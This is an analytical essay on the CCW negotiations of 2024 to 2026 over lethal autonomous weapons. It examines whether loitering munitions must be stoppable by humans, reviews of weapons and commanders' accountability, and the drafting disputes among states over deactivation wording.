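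If the munition can be aborted after launch, the reviewers need to ask whether its use would be lawful without that ability. For example, an army might consider it acceptable to use the munition near towns only because an operator can break off the attack. Whether that use is lawful then depends partly on the radio link and the operator's ability to react. Reviewers should test both under the jamming and workload they expect in war. If the operator often fails to stop the attack in these tests, reviewers should approve the munition only for places where the army could lawfully use it without the link.

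The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. This plausibly includes a software update that makes a munition continue its attack after losing its signal, if it would previously have turned back.

A weapons review cannot guarantee that a particular launch will be lawful, because the reviewers do not know what will be near the target that day. Jensen acknowledges that states do not always strictly observe the duty to conduct these reviews. The ICRC considers reviews essential but thinks they cannot replace internationally agreed limits, partly because states disagree about which limits the law already imposes.

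### The responsibility of the commander who launches

Responsibility for unlawful attacks was controversial before anyone discussed autonomous weapons. At the conference that drafted Additional Protocol I, Switzerland objected that the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" might make junior soldiers responsible for decisions that belonged to their superiors. According to Jensen, Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar concerns. But most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover junior officers who have to make serious decisions in close combat.

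Jensen argues from this history that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability, because responsibility falls on commanders at several levels and on the people who develop, review and approve the weapons. This argument is broadly convincing for a weapon nobody can stop, since its commander and crew are easy to identify, but it is harder to decide which outcomes the commander has to answer for.

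Suppose a commander launches a Harpy to search an area with a bus route for six hours, and after four hours the munition hits a radar beside a full bus. The ICRC expects commanders to account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. A bus on a bus route is foreseeable, so the commander should have considered it before launch and cannot defend himself by saying he did not know about this particular bus. If the Harpy had instead been searching a closed military area and hit a radar beside refugees who had unexpectedly driven in, the commander would probably have done nothing unlawful.

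If an operator could have called off the attack, the operator would have had a duty to do so on seeing the bus. The commander would still be responsible for the decision to launch and for whether the operator had enough time and information. Without a way to abort the attack, no operator can step in after launch, so the commander's forecast has to be more accurate.

A poor forecast is not necessarily a crime. The ICTY committee found that neither the aircrews nor the commanders in the Djakovica attack had failed to take precautions recklessly enough to sustain criminal charges. A commander who carelessly overlooks a bus route might escape conviction, although his state could still be responsible for violating Article 57. Jensen cites a proposal by the legal scholar Laura Dickinson to rely more on administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms. These do not require proof of criminal intent,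 and they can also address failures that no individual caused alone, such as bad maps or poor training.

A commander might also choose a weapon without a video link to avoid learning anything during the attack that would require him to cancel it. Article 57(2)(b) would then never require him to cancel, because nothing would become apparent to him. But if he expected civilians nearby and had a suitable weapon with a working link, his choice would be hard to reconcile with the duty to take constant care, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence that he knew of the risk when he launched.

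## How did the power to stop a weapon become a proposed rule?

In the UN talks of 2024 to 2026, the drafts left the termination criterion out of the definition of autonomous weapons and instead proposed the power to stop a weapon as a measure of human control. A definition with that criterion would exempt every weapon that somebody can stop. When the power to stop is a requirement instead, a weapon that nobody can stop is covered and breaks the rule. However, the proposal had so many qualifications that it might require very little.

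### One munition under two treaties

Suppose a company makes a loitering munition that selects radars to attack by itself and has no radio receiver, so nobody can stop it after launch. Two imaginary treaties each forbid the weapons they cover from searching for more than two hours. Treaty A covers weapons that select their own targets and that nobody can stop after launch. Treaty B covers all weapons that select their own targets, and also requires that a human be able to stop them.

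| | Treaty A: termination criterion in the definition | Treaty B: power to stop as a requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The munition as built | In scope; may search for two hours | In scope and in breach |
| The company adds a receiver for a stop command | Out of scope; may search for as long as its fuel lasts | In scope; meets the rule on stopping, but may still search for only two hours |

The receiver exempts the company from all of Treaty A, but it satisfies only one rule of Treaty B. If Treaty A's only rule were a ban on the weapons it covers, and Treaty B had only that one rule, the two treaties would forbid the same munitions. The choice between them therefore matters most when states also want limits on search time, targets or testing.

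Treaty B is harder to negotiate because it covers the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, and would put any state that owns Harpies in breach on the day it took effect. The definition does not exempt these weapons, so a state that wants to keep them has to seek exceptions in the rule itself, such as "where feasible" or "as needed". Much of the argument in Geneva has been about such exceptions.

### Earlier rules on ending an attack

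The American directive already contains two such requirements. One covers ending an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, and the other covers engagements that exceed their intended time or area. Both are internal rules that the Pentagon can change on its own.

According to the American delegation, the Group of Governmental Experts accepted in its 2019 report that complying with international humanitarian law might require people to intervene in a weapon's operation, to the extent feasible. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross went further and asked states to adopt binding rules that would ensure human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

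The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which is not legally binding, calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. That ability would help with a munition that turned towards the wrong town. It applies less clearly to the case of the bus beside the radar, because the munition is doing what its makers intended and only the surroundings have changed.

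### What "and/or" permits

The GGE's chair revised his rolling text repeatedly between November 2024 and September 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows. The version that the GGE on LAWS published in December 2025 listed five measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. The fourth was to ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

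"And/or" means that one of the two is enough.

| Weapon | Can a person deactivate it in time? | Built-in mechanism? | Does it satisfy the measure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship's gun with an off switch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition with a data link | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loitering munition without a link that destroys itself after six hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition with neither | No | No | No |

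The munition in the third row satisfies the measure although nobody can stop it. If a bus parks beside the radar in the fourth hour, the timer does not prevent the attack. The words "in a timely manner" apply only to deactivation, so the draft set no limit on how late the self-destruction may come. It also did not require a human to do the deactivating.

Replacing "and/or" with "and" would close this gap but create another problem. A ship's gun would then need a built-in mechanism as well as an off switch, and a timer that shut the gun down during a missile attack could get the crew killed. The ICRC's own proposal handles this better because it accepts a self-destruct mechanism only where human intervention is not feasible. The December draft did not rank the two options, so a state could choose the timer even if a data link would have been cheap and reliable.

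The measure also concerned deactivating the weapon, not cancelling a single attack. An operator who needs a minute to shut down an air-defence battery therefore arguably satisfies it, even if every engagement lasts ten seconds.

### What "should" binds

The December draft was a non-binding working text for "a set of elements of an instrument", and under its opening words no part was agreed until everything was. Its choice of verb still matters because a future treaty could copy the wording.

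The draft worded some provisions more strongly than others. Using lethal autonomous weapons systems that are inherently indiscriminate was "prohibited", and states "must" ensure individual accountability. The list of control measures, which included deactivation, began with "should". In a treaty, "should" would normally make deactivation a recommendation, which a state could decline to follow without breaking the law. The list also included the words "inter alia" (among other things), so a state could argue that it had ensured human control by some other means.

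The sentences around the list give some support to a stronger reading. The draft described human judgement and control as "needed" to ensure compliance with international law, and its last paragraph on the subject required states to take the measures into account in design, development and use. A state ordering a new munition would therefore have had to consider an abort capability, but it could still have decided against one.

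Delegations treated some verbs as stronger than others. On 3 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia wanted to replace "should" with "are encouraged to" in a paragraph on accountability, and Ireland replied that "should" was already quite weak. The United States accepted "must" only where a sentence reflected an existing legal obligation, and offered "need to" for another paragraph. Under the American test, a general requirement to build in an abort capability could hardly use "must", because existing law does not clearly contain such a requirement. The test is a problem for anyone who wants a new rule, because a new rule is not yet a legal obligation.

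### The dispute of 1 September

The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 still included the measure. In its August working paper, the ICRC called the draft's control measures essential and asked states to keep them as detailed as they were. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the elements to keep.

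Several delegations used nearly the same words in that day's debate, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The United Arab Emirates approved of the provision that people could deactivate or neutralize LAWS in a timely manner, calling it an important operational guarantee. Ecuador and Sri Lanka also spoke of deactivating or neutralizing the weapon in time. If these delegations were following the text closely, the measure had changed since December. "Timely" now seemed to apply to neutralization too, so it was less clear that a six-hour timer would be enough.

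The United States objected to "in a timely manner", arguing that IHL does not impose abstract time limits on weapons. It proposed wording based on the CCW's rules for mines, under which states would take feasible steps to deactivate or neutralize a LAWS once it no longer served its military purpose. This wording would not protect the bus, because a munition about to destroy an enemy radar is still serving its purpose.

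But the American delegation also offered a separate measure, partly in response to Ireland's concern that a long time might pass between human judgement and the weapon's effects. It would cover steps, to the extent feasible, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise monitor the weapon and intervene. In substance, this is closer to an abort capability than anything in the December draft, because it concerns the individual attack and a timer would not satisfy it.

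The measure's weakness is the word "feasible". The United States regarded a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and steps to limit civilian harm as always necessary, but said that intervening in a weapon's operation is sometimes not feasible. If states judge feasibility when they design or choose a weapon, the measure could require a data link in many cases. If they judge it while the weapon is in flight, a munition without a receiver automatically complies, because no one could intervene.

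China proposed that states developing LAWS should build in appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". Its example was small weapons that deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. The proposal at least addressed the design stage, when a receiver for stop commands has to be added. However, "as needed" would let each government decide whether its weapons need one. That is far less demanding than what China's foreign ministry had called for in 2021, which was that humans be able to suspend the weapons "at any time".

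Other delegations objected to making any of the measures compulsory. Israel considered them practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted to add "where appropriate". Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The ICRC considered them a minimum that was already flexible. It pointed out that the measures on limiting effects and on deactivation contained the word "can", so a user had to be *able* to deactivate the weapon but did not necessarily have to do it. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the measure dictates how commanders must fight, but a state whose weapon cannot be deactivated would still not meet the measure.

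### "Throughout the operation of the system"

Ireland made the strongest proposal of the week, in a neighbouring paragraph on human judgement. Under this proposal, people could control a weapon indirectly, but they would have to remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore thought this implied constant human control, which seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence weapon facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. Finland objected that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It added that a LAWS might do better than a person, because its onboard intelligence could break off an attack at any point.

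Finland is right about the point of no return, which the diving munition in the earlier example reached 800 metres from the target. Finland's second point depends on what the machine can recognise, and a munition that senses only radar signals cannot recognise a bus.

Norway tried to defend the Irish proposal by reading it to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. It did not think this required constant direct control. That is sound, since people can have a power without using it continuously, just as a driver can have working brakes without always pressing them. But Norway also held that the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Circumstances can change at almost any moment of a six-hour search, so on Norway's reading, too, people would need some way to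 stop the weapon at most points in the flight.

Pakistan argued that a careful decision before launch might not be enough, because care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is "an ability to act". If the text required only care, a diligent commander would meet the requirement whatever the weapon could do. The two accounts of human control in the 2021 Dutch report differ in the same way.

A smaller dispute was over how many times a weapon may attack before it needs new permission. The chair had removed a reference to the "number of engagements". Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the change. Norway called such a limit a practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended. A limit would also give people a chance to stop between strikes, like the pause between the two bombs at Grdelica.

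The table below applies the main proposals to the munition that has no link but destroys itself after six hours.

| Proposal | Main condition | Would the munition satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 draft | Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism | Yes |
| Measure as delegations described it on 1 September | Timely deactivation or neutralization | Only if six hours counts as timely |
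| United States, on neutralization | Feasible measures once the weapon no longer serves its purpose | Probably |
| United States, on intervention | Feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement | Only if no link was feasible |
| China | Appropriate capabilities "as needed" | Yes, if its owner sees no need for a stop command |
| Ireland | Capacity to give effect to human judgement throughout | No |

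### Did the measure survive?

On the morning of 3 September the chair presented a revised draft that dropped the old paragraph 34, according to the United Nations transcript. The corresponding paragraph in the December text would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. The chair said he had deleted the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He described mostly stylistic changes to the control measures and did not mention removing the measure on deactivation.

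In the general debate, Stop Killer Robots said the draft still contained specific measures for human control, but feared that governments could read them as a list of options. It also disliked the new words "as feasible" in the paragraph before the list. Sri Lanka wanted these words deleted because they might turn a legal duty into a matter of operational preference. The chair sent the whole group of paragraphs to an informal meeting that evening, which has no public transcript.

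The delegations were still working on the text on Friday 4 September, when the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven. Human Rights Watch places the end of the session in the early hours of 5 September. On the afternoon of the 4th, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey referred to item D of paragraph 36 as a provision on changes to a weapon's mission parameters, so the text still listed at least four control measures a few hours before the adoption. On 1 September, item D had been the measure on deactivation. The chair had since split one of the items in two, which would have moved deactivation to E, so Turkey's description of D does not show that deactivation had been deleted.

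Accounts published after the adoption do not make clear whether deactivation stayed in the final text. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Deactivation is not on its list of cuts, though the list may be incomplete. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. According to the United Nations, the chair presented the adopted report to the review conference's preparatory committee a week later. He said it specified how people exercise control and included "relevant measures in this regard", but did not name the measures.

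At the same meeting, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute. This complaint may not have been about deactivation, since on 3 September Austria had expressly regretted the loss of the paragraph on manufacturing, as had Brazil, Belgium, New Zealand and Germany.

The measure on deactivation therefore probably survived in some form, but there is no published quotation of it from the adopted text to confirm this or show how strong it is. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public on the day of the announcement. UNODA (2026) has since listed the final report among the session's documents as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and its wording would settle the question.

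The loss of the references to design may matter even if the measure survived. Someone has to specify a munition's receiver years before an attack, and a measure that applies only to use influences that person indirectly, through commanders who refuse to launch weapons without a receiver.

### What Turkey and Russia mean by "control"

The group also changed the key phrase "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had supported the change because the old phrase might suggest continuing human control over the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" in front of it could include a machine's control over itself. A munition that broke off an attack based on its own sensors would then be under control even if nobody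 could communicate with it. The chair's draft limited this danger by stating that humans exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that it understood the references to control and human judgement as setting no legal standard beyond existing IHL. It said they should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the elements created no new obligations and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

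Turkey reads the report as requiring the power to stop a weapon only where existing law already does. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the protocol's rule on cancelling attacks does not bind it as a treaty obligation. It could accept the report and still buy munitions that nobody can stop, provided it could use them lawfully. Turkey listed several paragraphs in which it took "must" to reflect existing obligations. The list did not include the paragraph with the control measures, which slightly suggests that the measures did not begin with "must", though the list was not exhaustive.

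Russia held that states should choose the forms and methods of human control themselves. Under this position, the ability to abort an attack is one of many possible forms of control. A government could instead set strict limits on the search area, and no other state could object to its choice of method. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought LAWS could reduce the harm done in war.

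Both readings have some merit. Turkey's is close to what many Western delegations said, since Denmark, Bulgaria and the ICRC also denied that the law requires constant direct control. But the ICRC wanted every state to have to apply specific measures, because users must be able to limit a weapon's effects in a particular attack. Russia would leave the choice of measures to each government.

### The mandate of November 2026

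By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority, but the convention decides by consensus. At the review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting these negotiations, according to AP reporting in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

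Some delegations at the UN talks objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. A News reports that the mandate, adopted early on 21 November, gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

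The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate. States could ban a loitering munition that nobody can stop, or allow it with limits on its targets and search time. Whether the instrument is legally binding will not decide between these outcomes. A binding protocol that kept the "and/or" wording of December 2025 would still allow a self-destruct timer in place of a human who can call off the attack. States could call for such a human in a political declaration, but it would not legally oblige any of them to provide one.
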